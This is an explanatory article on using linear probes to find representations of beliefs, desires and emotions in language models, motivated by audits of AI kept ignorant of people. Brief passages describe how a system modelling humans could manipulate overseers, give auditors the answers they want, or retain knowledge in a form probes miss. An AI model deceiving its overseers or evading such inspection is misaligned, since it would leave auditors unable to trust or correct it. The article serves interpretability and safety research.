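# Probing Neural Networks for Concepts of Persons, Minds and Deception

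## What a probe is and why auditors look for people and minds

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal state contains. A researcher runs a trained network on a set of inputs, records the numbers it computes along the way, and then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the inputs from those numbers alone. For example, a probe might predict whether a sentence mentions a person. If it does so correctly on sentences outside its training set, the network's internal numbers must encode that distinction in some form. Early work on language models used probes to look for grammar, such as the tense of a verb. Researchers have since used them to look for information about people, what a character in a story believes, and deception.

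Part of the interest comes from AI safety. Some researchers have argued for building powerful AI systems that know as little as possible about people, because such systems would have a hard time deceiving them. An auditor certifying such a system would need to check that it had stayed ignorant. The auditor would have to examine the system's internals, because a system that did understand people could, when asked, give the answer the auditor hoped for.

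### Inside a language model

The networks being probed are mostly transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running total for each token, from the bottom of the stack to the top, is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer and one input position.

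Gaperon, the language model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 activations in the residual stream alone, or about 13 million numbers.

Each layer updates the stream through attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head reads the stream there and at earlier tokens, then adds the result to the current token's stream. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. Because heads can't read later tokens, only the final token's stream can contain information from the entire input, so researchers often take activations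 there.

Every component writes into the same stream, so a researcher can also pick a direction in it, meaning a particular weighted mixture of those 4,096 numbers, and follow that direction from layer to layer. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) relies on this property.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe looks for a direction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers at many points in a machine: each takes a reading and leaves the machine as it was. For a yes-or-no property the linear probe is

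p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the bias. The product w·x multiplies each entry of x by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1, so p serves as an estimate of the probability that the property holds. Take a toy activation of three numbers, x = (1, 0.4, 0.2), with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The sum is 2 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77.

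Logistic regression fits w and b by minimizing the average loss over the labelled examples. The loss for each example is −log p if the property holds and −log(1 − p) if it does not, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

A probe's success depends mostly on how a network arranges information, and only loosely on how much it has. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. The image file's raw computer code holds at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from a printout of the code. Similarly, a network's layers can only rearrange or discard information about the input, but rearranging it can make it easier for a weighted sum to extract. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe for the category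 of object in a photograph was wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels and 31% of the time at the last block, with the error falling almost steadily in between.

A story about somebody's mistake, given to a language model as text, already contains everything needed to work out what that person believes. A powerful enough probe could work this out itself, and the researcher would credit the network with the probe's reasoning. Keeping the probe linear guards against this, but a linear probe misses any concept that the network does not represent as a direction.

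A high score on the probe's own training examples means very little. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 activations, barring unusual alignments among them. Researchers therefore hold some examples back and report accuracy on those. Suppose there are eight held-out sentences, four that mention a person and four that do not. The probe gives the first four scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43, and the other four 0.71, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.10. If any score above 0.5 counts as a yes, the probe gets six of the eight right, an accuracy of 75%.

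Accuracy depends on the cut-off, but the other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The eight sentences make 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The positives at 0.92 and 0.81 score higher than all four negatives, and those at 0.66 and 0.43 score higher than three each, which gives 14 out of 16, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Lowering the bias b by 2 reduces every score and leaves only the top sentence above 0.5, so accuracy falls to five out of eight, but the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. This makes AUROC useful when scores shift from one kind of text to another, but a good AUROC doesn't help an auditor decide where to set the cut-off.

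Even a good held-out score needs a baseline. Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews other comparisons, including Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives words random labels so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. If a probe scored 87% on the real labels and 80% on the random ones, most of its score would be weak evidence about the network.

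Researchers often use three other tools alongside probes. Steering adds a direction to a network's activations during a run to see whether its behaviour changes. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another to check whether the output changes as predicted. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels and rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret each entry, or feature, by looking at the inputs that activate it.

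### The case for an AI that knows little about people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the argument for avoiding human models, meaning anything a system learns about human preferences, thinking or behaviour. Its main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system and produces plans that look good and come with supporting evidence. If the system knows about transport but nothing about the people judging its plans, then looking good is decent evidence that a plan is good. If it also has an accurate picture of what human reviewers approve of, some of its success may come from suiting the reviewers, who have no independent way to tell. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past exam papers. The student's score rises but becomes weaker evidence of how well they understand the subject.

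Their other main argument is about mistakes in building a system, and it bears more directly on what an auditor should look for. A system with a good model of human psychology is much better at getting past a security team or persuading an overseer. Kumar and Garrabrant think that systems that model people are close, in the space of possible designs, to systems that manipulate them, so a developer who aims for the first and makes an ordinary error may end up with the second. A system that knows only chemistry would be less able to manipulate people after the same error.

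They acknowledge that keeping a system ignorant of people has drawbacks, and the first they raise is that it could make the system less useful. Developers normally rely on human wishes and judgements to convey what counts as a good result. Without them, somebody has to specify every task without referring to people. Even if someone manages this for theorem proving or for manufacturing at atomic precision, it is still unclear how that leads to a better future. This ignorance is also hard to achieve, because even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them.

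*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) develops the idea into a proposal called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's internals, to make sure it considers nothing else. Taken strictly, this excludes reasoning about human psychology and about the model's own situation, such as the fact that it is a program being tested. The appeal is a system that could cure major diseases without having the ability to deceive anyone.

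The most serious objection, also Hubinger's, is that STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot help with alignment, the work of making later AI systems pursue what people want, because that work requires thinking about people. STEM AI could therefore speed up dangerous technology without improving safety. The sandbox alone would not make the model harmless either. Hubinger expects that a STEM AI trained to the theoretical limit would probably have goals that conflict with human ones, and notes that a model which never considers anything outside its sandbox could still build other models that do. The proposal's safety therefore depends heavily on the inspection.

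Looking through the training data cannot replace probing the network if technical material carries traces of its human authors. But probing has a weakness that follows from Kumar and Garrabrant's point about audits in general. When auditors reject a flawed system and developers debug it and try again, the cycle favours systems that get past the audit. They think this pressure is weaker than the pressure from building human judgement into the system directly, and that seems right, but it still exists. Developers who retrain until a probe for human psychology detects nothing may end up with a network that still has knowledge of people in a form the probe cannot detect.

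### Beliefs that differ from the facts

Most knowledge about people is harmless. A model of bridge loads, for example, may well include the weight of a pedestrian. Manipulation, however, requires an understanding of minds, including what someone wants and believes and how to make them believe something false. This understanding depends on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them.

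The best-known test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne task, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave to children in a 1985 study. *"Theory of Mind" as a Mechanism of Selective Attention* (Leslie, 2000) retells the story. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter checks that the child has followed by asking where Sally put the marble in the beginning and where it is now, then asks where Sally will look for it. A child who tracks only the marble will answer "the box". The right answer is the basket, and to reach it the child has to attribute to Sally a belief that the child knows to be false. If Sally had watched the move, a child with no notion of belief could have answered correctly by saying where the marble was. In the 1985 study, 85% of typically developing four-year-olds and 86% of children with Down syndrome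 passed, compared with 20% of autistic children, who were older than both other groups.

Even so, a correct answer might not require any notion of a mind. Sally's belief is an out-of-date record of where the marble was, and other records go out of date too. In 1990 Zaitchik devised a parallel task with a camera. The child photographs a toy cat on a chair, and the experimenter moves the cat to a bed and asks where it is in the photograph. When Leslie and Thaiss gave both kinds of task to autistic children, they did almost perfectly on the photographs and badly on the beliefs. Leslie takes this as evidence that the belief task calls on an ability specific to reasoning about minds. We can't assume the same of a neural network. A probe that seems to detect Sally's belief may be detecting a stale location, in which case it would work just as well on the photograph task.

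Researchers who test language models replace the dolls with text. In an example from Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story and misses it in the other. The researchers pair each version with a statement, such as "the pitcher contains oat milk", and give the statement two labels. The protagonist belief label marks whether the statement is true as far as Noor knows, and the oracle belief label marks whether it is true for a reader who sees everything. The labels differ only when Noor misses the swap. Zhu and colleagues found attention heads from which linear probes could predict both labels.

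### Decodable, used, expressed

The sentence "the model represents Sally's belief" can mean that the belief is decodable, so some probe can predict from the activations where Sally thinks the marble is. It can also mean that the network uses the belief, so altering the relevant part of the activations changes the answer to match. Or it can mean that the model's behaviour expresses the belief, because the model answers "the basket".

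A probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't use. Researchers train the probe after the network has finished learning, and Belinkov points out that this training doesn't involve the task the network was built for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

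Behaviour can also suggest an ability that a system lacks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a robot with one rule, to move its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether an animal or a child recognises its own reflection, without recognising anything. A language model may likewise pass a false-belief task without reasoning about beliefs. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. Failure is ambiguous too. Language models that gave correct answers about a bag of popcorn mislabelled "chocolate" went wrong when the bag was transparent, and Hu and colleagues note that the models may have a poor grasp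 of transparency rather than of beliefs. People also did worse on altered versions like this one, though not as badly as the models.

Behaviour is the easiest thing to test in a system that is supposed to know little about people, but clean results there are the least reassuring, because auditors fear a system that understands people and does not show it. Evidence that the network uses a concept is the most informative about danger and the hardest to get, since somebody has to intervene in the network and predict the effect in advance. A probe that finds representations of beliefs in a science-only model gives the auditor a reason to start on these interventions. A probe that finds nothing is less reassuring than it seems, because the concept may be in a layer, token position or format that the probe cannot read.

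## Reading attributed beliefs, desires and intentions from activations

Probing for a belief requires stories in which a character's belief changes while almost everything else stays the same. BigToM, a dataset that Gandhi and colleagues released in 2023, was built for this, and the main experiments on belief in language models use it. GPT-4 wrote the stories by filling in a template. Each story has a character, something the character wants, something they perceive, the belief they form as a result, and an event that then changes the facts. In one story, Noor, a barista, wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The dataset has 200 templates with 25 variants each, for a total of 5,000 test items.

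One sentence near the end, on whether Noor sees the swap, makes it a true-belief or a false-belief story. The researchers then set one of three tasks. The forward-belief task asks what Noor believes, given whether she saw the swap. The forward-action task asks what she will do next. The backward-belief task omits whether she saw the swap and describes her behaviour, such as going back to the fridge for more oat milk, so a reader must infer her belief from her actions.

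### A probe for every attention head

Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, each story followed by a statement such as "the milk pitcher contains almond milk", with no question or instruction. They recorded the output of every attention head at the final token. Mistral-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each input produced 1,024 vectors. For each head they trained one linear probe on the oracle belief label (whether the statement is true) and another on the protagonist belief label (whether it is true as far as Noor knows).

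Many heads predicted the oracle's belief well. They were spread over all but the earliest layers, and the best were in the middle. The protagonist's belief was much harder to predict. Most heads did no better than guessing, but one group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on the validation data. That figure slightly overestimates their accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random splits of the data, the best protagonist head averaged 78.3%.

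| Label | Guessing | Best head, average | On true-belief stories | On false-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle belief | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Protagonist belief | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both at once | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

The last two columns matter because a probe that only detected true statements would get the protagonist label right on every true-belief story and wrong on every false-belief story. The best protagonist head did almost equally well on both kinds of story.

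A score of 78% is also better than it looks. The protagonist label depends on whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. She believes the true statement if she saw it and the false one if she missed it. If the two facts are the axes of a square, the four possible cases are its corners, and the two cases where Noor believes the statement are diagonally opposite. No straight line can separate them from the other two. When the four cases are equally common, a line can classify at most three of them correctly, or 75%. So if a head encoded only these two facts, each along its own direction, a linear probe on it could not beat 75%, and logistic regression would normally score near 50%.

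Zhu and colleagues tested their ten best protagonist heads against a 75% threshold, and all ten narrowly passed, with averages between 76.5% and 78.3%. The result still suggests that these heads, all in the same layer, encode information the network has already combined, closer to "true as far as the protagonist knows" than to a list of facts about the story.

The probe for both beliefs merges the two labels into one label with four values. It computes a score for each value, z_k = w_k·x + b_k, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j). For example, scores of 2, 0.5, 0 and −1 give the first value a probability of about 0.71. The probe's 79% accuracy is weaker evidence about Noor's beliefs than the 78.3% above it, even though guessing would give only 25%. The four-way probe has a separate set of weights for each corner of the square, so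 it can pick out all four, and a head that encoded only the two plain facts could score 100%.

The same problem affects probes with more capacity. When Zhu and colleagues used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units as the probe, accuracy rose overall. They take this as a sign that some heads store beliefs in a more complex form. The increase could equally mean that the probe combined the two facts itself.

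Better evidence comes from changing the stories. The heads that did well on forward belief also tended to do well on forward action and backward belief, and the probes found similar directions in all three tasks. Backward-belief stories never mention whether Noor saw the swap, so a probe for that task can't rely on that sentence. Zhu and colleagues also tried ToMi, a 2019 benchmark in a very different style. In one ToMi story, Evelyn leaves the cellar, Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope, and the statement describes an action, looking for the belt in the bathtub. Across Mistral's heads, four-way accuracy on ToMi and on BigToM correlated at 0.86, though the directions were less similar than between BigToM tasks. A second model, DeepSeek-7B, showed the same general pattern, with the oracle's belief much easier to decode than the protagonist's.

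To find which words mattered most to these directions, they projected a head's activation onto the direction for "the protagonist believes it and it is false" and computed how sensitive the projection was to each word of the story. The most influential passages were those a person would need to work out what the character believes: the character's desire and first action, the event that changed the facts, and the sentence on whether the character noticed.

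Transfer between tasks shows that the tasks share some information that a probe can find, but the model might not use that information in any of them. Transfer therefore doesn't show that the representations have a causal role in the model's behaviour, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from it that they probably do. Steering is a more direct test, and Zhu and colleagues found that pushing activations along the four-way direction changed the model's answers.

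Without steering, Mistral's answers were a poor guide to what its activations contained. When asked what the character believed, it chose correctly on 95% of true-belief stories but only 33% of false-belief stories, where it mostly answered with the facts instead. Yet a linear probe on a single attention head in the same model identified the protagonist's belief correctly on about three-quarters of the false-belief stories.

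### Model size, fine-tuning and wording

Two models of the same size can't show at what size such a representation appears. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) ran the forward-belief experiment on twelve models. Six were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one of them fine-tuned. The other six were Llama-2 models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Each Llama-2 size came in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version, fine-tuned on example conversations and human feedback. The probes read the residual stream at the final token instead of individual attention heads.

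Probes decoded oracle belief accurately in every model. Accuracy reached 95% even in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, and it rose to nearly 100% within the first layers of the larger models. This is almost no evidence of social knowledge, because a model can check a statement against a story without any notion of a mind.

Protagonist belief appeared later, in the intermediate layers, and varied widely between models. Llama-2-13B reached about 80%, while Pythia-12B, which is almost the same size, reached only about 60%. Bortoletto and colleagues attributed the gap to training data, since Llama-2 trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Fine-tuning added up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, which brought these smaller models level with or above base models twice their size. The gain was marginal at 70 billion parameters.

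Probe accuracy rose with model size in both families. Bortoletto and colleagues fit logarithmic curves to the results for the base models and a straight line to those for the Llama-2 chat models. Each Llama-2 fit uses only three points, so its closeness is weak evidence for the shape of the trend. Each point is also the accuracy at the model's best layer, and choosing the best of many probes raises that figure slightly.

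The Pythia-12B result should worry anyone hoping to certify that a model knows nothing about people. Pythia was trained on a broad collection of ordinary text, full of people who want things and make mistakes, yet a linear probe for protagonist belief reached only about 60% accuracy. If a science-only model of the same size also scored 60%, the score would not distinguish it from a model trained on ordinary text. The fine-tuning gains also suggest that a low score may not last. Fine-tuning may have created the representation, or it may have rearranged information already in the base model into a form that a linear probe can read at the final token. We can't determine which from probe accuracy.

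Bortoletto and colleagues also checked that their probes were not simply memorising. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, while those trained on the true labels kept most of their accuracy when the researchers reduced the activations to far fewer principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This is convenient for an auditor, because a probe with fewer weights needs fewer labelled stories.

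In the early layers, the protagonist probes did worse than random guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which often began within the first ten training steps. When they stopped training sooner on one model, its probes returned to chance. They found the same problem when they reproduced the Mistral experiment, and noticed that Zhu and colleagues' code had raised every below-chance accuracy to 50%. Some heads that appear to be at chance in Zhu and colleagues' results were therefore below it.

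They then changed the prompt in four ways that should not alter the right answer.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the protagonist probe | Effect on the oracle probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower accuracy | Accuracy stays high |
| An unrelated statement from another story, such as "The water valve is closed", after the real one | Lower accuracy in all models | Slight fall, to around 95% |
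| "In the end" before the statement | Generally lower accuracy, although the researchers expected it to help | Accuracy stays high |
| A sentence in the story giving the character's initial belief | Higher accuracy | Accuracy stays high |

The gain in the last row is not very surprising, because in half of the stories Noor misses the swap, so her initial belief is also her final one and the extra sentence reveals it. The unrelated statement is harder to interpret. The probe reads only the final token, and the extra statement moves that token further from the sentence about Noor, so some of the loss may come from where the probe reads rather than from what the network represents. But the oracle probe had the same limitation, and its performance barely fell. The result for "in the end" is the most informative of the four, because this ordinary phrase makes the statement slightly clearer, yet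 it made Noor's belief harder to decode. An auditor who finds nothing with one wording has learned only about that wording, and should try several others before drawing any conclusion about the model.

### Beliefs about figures in a video

Models that take video as well as text give a similar result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, built a dataset called GridToM from a simple two-dimensional world. Each map has three rooms and two agents, and the video shows an agent moving into rooms and closing doors. Once an agent closes a door, it can't perceive anything on the other side. The dataset has 1,296 pairs of video and text, half with a true belief and half with a false one.

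Li, Liu and colleagues probed the attention heads of two models with about seven billion parameters each, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Many heads from the middle layers through to the last predicted the protagonist's belief, but those in the initial layers did not. The predictive heads were spread across far more of the network than in Mistral, which the researchers attribute partly to the simplicity of the grid world. They had only 148 training and validation samples and around a thousand heads to choose from, so a few heads would score well by chance, but chance is a harder explanation to accept for whole layers of high-scoring heads.

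Their labels, however, differ slightly from those used for Mistral. A positive example had to combine the right viewpoint with the right belief, while a negative example could have the wrong viewpoint or the wrong belief. Part of the probes' accuracy may therefore come from detecting whose viewpoint the input shows rather than what that person believes.

GridToM also shows why a test needs both true-belief and false-belief stories. On questions about what an agent believes about the world, GPT-4o, given video and text together, answered every false-belief question correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. It would have had a perfect score on a test that used only the false-belief questions. Mistral had the opposite bias on BigToM.

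### Desire and intention

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) tried to extract desires and intentions as well as beliefs from dialogues. In one set of dialogues, two speakers bargain over food, water and firewood. In the other, one person tries to persuade another. The models were Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

One study ran a dialogue through a model, took the activations at a chosen layer, and inserted them into a second copy of the model. It then asked the second copy questions in ordinary language, such as how much each speaker wants each item. The answers show what the second copy can recover from the activations. This was the study's main method, rather than a linear probe. The reported results are the best for Llama-3 across the layers tried, with one figure for each speaker.

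| Mental state | Bargaining (agent 1 / agent 2) | Persuasion (persuader / persuadee) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 25% / 28% | 61% / 58% |
| Desire | 41% / 37% | 53% / 72% |
| Intention | 15% / 16% | 43% / 88% |

Li, Shi and Deng conclude that intention is consistently harder to recover than belief or desire. That is true of the bargaining dialogues and of the persuader, but the persuadee's intention was the easiest thing in the table to recover. Each kind of question has its own set of possible answers, so differences between the percentages may reflect the number of options. Some information about desires and intentions survives in the activations, but these results don't support a ranking of mental states by difficulty.

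The results also disagree with those of the belief probes about which layers work best. Accuracy was highest in roughly the first six layers and fell sharply in later ones. In the bargaining dialogues, Llama-3's accuracy on belief fell from over 25% at layer 2 to between 6% and 9% at layer 24. The linear probes, by contrast, found the protagonist's belief in the middle layers and failed in the early ones. The simplest explanation is that the second copy did the reasoning. Early activations are still close to the original text, and a complete language model can infer what a speaker wants from something close to the text. This is an extreme case of the overpowered probe problem. However, Li, Shi and Deng report that a separate layer-by-layer classification on Qwen2.5 also did best in the early layers, so the disagreement may be partly real.

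They also suggest that mental states mature in stages, as in human development, because Llama-3's accuracy for the persuader peaked at layer 2 for belief, layer 4 for desire and layer 6 for intention. The peaks are too flat to support this. Accuracy on the persuader's intention, for example, was 43.4% at layer 6 and 42.4% at layer 2.

This kind of readout has a further weakness for an auditor, because it works only if the second copy can interpret questions about desires. If a science-only model fails, the activations may contain nothing about desires, or the copy reading them may be unable to interpret the question. A linear probe does not have this problem, since the researcher supplies its labels.

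### Jealousy and other emotions

Earlier work found directions in language models for basic emotions such as joy, sadness and anger. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied jealousy in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They studied the jealousy a person feels when somebody else outdoes them, which psychologists distinguish from romantic jealousy. According to psychological theory, it depends mainly on the other person's superiority and on how much the area of competition matters to the jealous person's sense of self.

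To find directions for superiority and relevance, Shou and Guan had another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, write 200 pairs of short scenes. The scenes in each pair were meant to differ in only one factor. In a pair about superiority, for example, one scene shows the main character doing badly while a peer excels. The direction for a factor is the average activation for its "high" scenes minus the average for its "low" ones. This method needs no trained classifier, but like a linear probe it assumes that the concept lies along a direction. Shou and Guan then removed the overlap between the two directions, so that the one for superiority would not also pick up relevance. Finally, they used regression to estimate how much each factor contributes to jealousy.

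The regression indicated that the models represent jealousy as a weighted combination of the two ingredients, with superiority as the trigger and relevance increasing the intensity. The representations became stable in the middle-to-late layers. The best part of the design is a placebo direction that Shou and Guan built for the day of the week, Tuesday or Thursday, which should have nothing to do with jealousy. A substantial weight on that direction would have meant that the method finds patterns even in unrelated concepts.

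Shou and Guan also propose that monitoring such directions could help to detect and suppress harmful emotional states in AI systems. But their scenes describe a character, and the directions capture what the model represents about that character's situation. A novelist can describe a jealous man accurately without being jealous. Similarly, evidence that a model can recognise jealousy in others is relevant to an audit for knowledge of people, but doesn't show that the model has any such state itself.

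### How far the evidence goes beyond belief

Belief is a better target for probes than desire, intention or jealousy because a belief can be false, so a story can test whether a probe tracks what the character believes or what is true. The experiments on the other three states have no equally sharp contrast. In BigToM, the sentence stating Noor's desire is the same in the true-belief and false-belief versions, so a probe cannot learn a desire label from them. In the jealousy scenes, the situation determines the answer, so a network could produce the same direction by representing "somebody did badly while a rival did well" without attributing a feeling to anyone.

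A better test for desire would feature a character who wants something that most people in the same situation would not, so that a model relying on what people usually want would get it wrong. Intention is harder to test because the test must distinguish it from both desire and action. Someone may want a second slice of cake but intend to refuse it, or intend to catch a train but miss it. A probe that only predicted the person's next action would pass many tests of intention without detecting intention.

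The same imbalance appears in earlier benchmarks that test models' answers rather than their activations. *ToMATO* (2025), also a benchmark of this kind, covers beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge because its predecessors concentrated on a few categories such as belief. Their questions about what one person thinks of another's mental state also dealt mainly with beliefs about beliefs.

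The evidence on agency, the more basic distinction between things that have goals and things that don't, is even weaker because none of these experiments varies it. Each story has a character, each dialogue has two speakers, and each grid world has two agents. Noor's belief can be decoded from Mistral's activations, but the experiment has no equivalent of Zaitchik's photograph task, so the probe's direction could represent any out-of-date record, not beliefs specifically.

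The models are also small and fairly old. The largest in any of these probing experiments is Llama-2-70B, from 2023. Accuracy on other people's beliefs was still rising with model size, so today's strongest models probably represent such beliefs at least as clearly. Outsiders can't easily check this extrapolation, because a probe needs access to a model's activations, which the developers of the leading models mostly keep private. Li, Shi and Deng name the same restriction as a limitation of their method.

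*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) points out that standard theory-of-mind tests are probably in models' training data, so a model may match the pattern of a familiar puzzle instead of tracking anyone's mental state. This is not a problem for Pythia on BigToM, because Pythia's training data is public and older than the test, but researchers would need new stories to test most later models.

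## Word cues and dataset flaws that imitate a representation of belief

A probe learns whichever pattern in the activations best predicts its labels. If a few words in each story predict the labels as well as the character's belief does, the probe can score well by detecting those words. An auditor could then get a false positive, because a science-only model that handles negation and tracks which object came last, but has no notion of a mind, could appear to represent Noor's beliefs.

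### The four cells of a BigToM story

BigToM is carefully designed but still susceptible to this problem. The true-belief and false-belief versions of a story are identical except for the sentence that says whether the character sees the change. Pairing each version with two statements gives four combinations.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains... | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
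|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | True | True |
| Yes | oat milk | False | False |
| No | almond milk | True | False |
| No | oat milk | False | True |

The oracle label depends only on the statement. "Almond milk" is true and "oat milk" is false whether or not Noor sees the swap. A network doesn't need to work out that a swap took place, because almond milk is the last drink mentioned in the story. Almond milk is also mentioned only once, while oat milk is mentioned three times. So comparing the statement with the most recent noun, or counting overlapping words, would be enough to get the oracle label right. This helps to explain how the smallest Pythia model discussed here, with only 70 million parameters, reached 95%.

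Neither cue predicts the protagonist label by itself. Noor believes the statement in one of the two cells where she sees the swap and in one of the two where she doesn't. She also believes it in one of the two cells where it names "almond milk" and in one of the two where it names "oat milk". Guessing from either cue alone gives 50% accuracy, but the two cues together determine the label. Suppose a rule marks a statement true if it names the last-mentioned object, and reverses that answer if the story contains "does not see". This rule gets all four cells right without using any information about who Noor is or what she wants.

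The rule would do slightly worse on the whole dataset. In another BigToM story, a pearl diver called Mei spots an oyster, and an octopus opens it, revealing no pearl inside. The rule fails here because the last object mentioned is a pearl, but the oyster is empty. Its overall score depends on how many of the 200 templates describe the change this way.

A linear probe could not apply the rule by itself, because a probe that uses the cues separately can score at most 75%. Mistral's best heads narrowly beat that limit, but they may have done so because the network had combined negation with word order. For example, if a head registered the last-mentioned object correctly 90% of the time and the negation correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, the combined answer would be right whenever both readings were right or both were wrong. That would happen 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of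 the time, which is about what the best head scored.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) provides the best evidence against this explanation. It found that the probes' directions for forward and backward belief are similar. Backward-belief stories have no negation for the rule to use, so it would score 50% on them. The simple two-cue rule is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, although the character's actions could supply other word cues.

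### Stories that would expose the rule

In stories like Noor's, the rule and the character's belief always give the same answer, so dividing or rebalancing the existing stories cannot separate the two. Separating them takes new stories in which their answers differ.

| Altered story | Answer from the two-cue rule | What the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Noor does not see the swap, but another barista tells her about it and she believes him | Oat milk | Almond milk |
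| Noor is in the stockroom during the swap | Almond milk | Oat milk |
| Noor sees a coworker pour in almond milk to replace the oat milk | Oat milk | Almond milk |
| John does not see Mark move the cat from a glass chest to a clear plastic box, but he looks around when he returns | The chest | The box |

The rule gets both statements wrong on all of these stories, so a probe that relied on it would score near 0%, while a probe that tracked belief would keep most of its original accuracy. Auditors should report results on the original and altered stories separately, because the rule would score 50% on an even mixture, which would hide the difference between the two sets. They need both sets because a probe that learned the rule backwards would score perfectly on the altered stories.

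Transparent containers are the least reliable item in the table, because a network that represents beliefs well may still have a poor grasp of transparency, which testimony and reworded negation don't require. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered such stories one step at a time and found that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, report that GPT-4 improved when the story included an added statement that the character could see through the object.

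### How models answer altered stories

Most of these alterations come from research on models' answers. In 2023, Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed standard false-belief tasks at the level of nine-year-old children. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) then made small changes to the same stories. In one, a trusted friend tells Sam that a bag labelled "chocolate" holds popcorn, and the model still gave a 97% probability that Sam believes it holds chocolate. When Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself, the figure was 87%. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model answered "basket" with 99% probability. A rule that names the cat's last-mentioned location and reverses the answer after a negation would make the same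 mistake.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. A machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right and fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised its answers. Shapira and colleagues reached a similar view in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They tested 15 models on six tasks and found that none performed robustly. According to Hu and colleagues, the result suggests that shallow heuristics could explain the models' successes.

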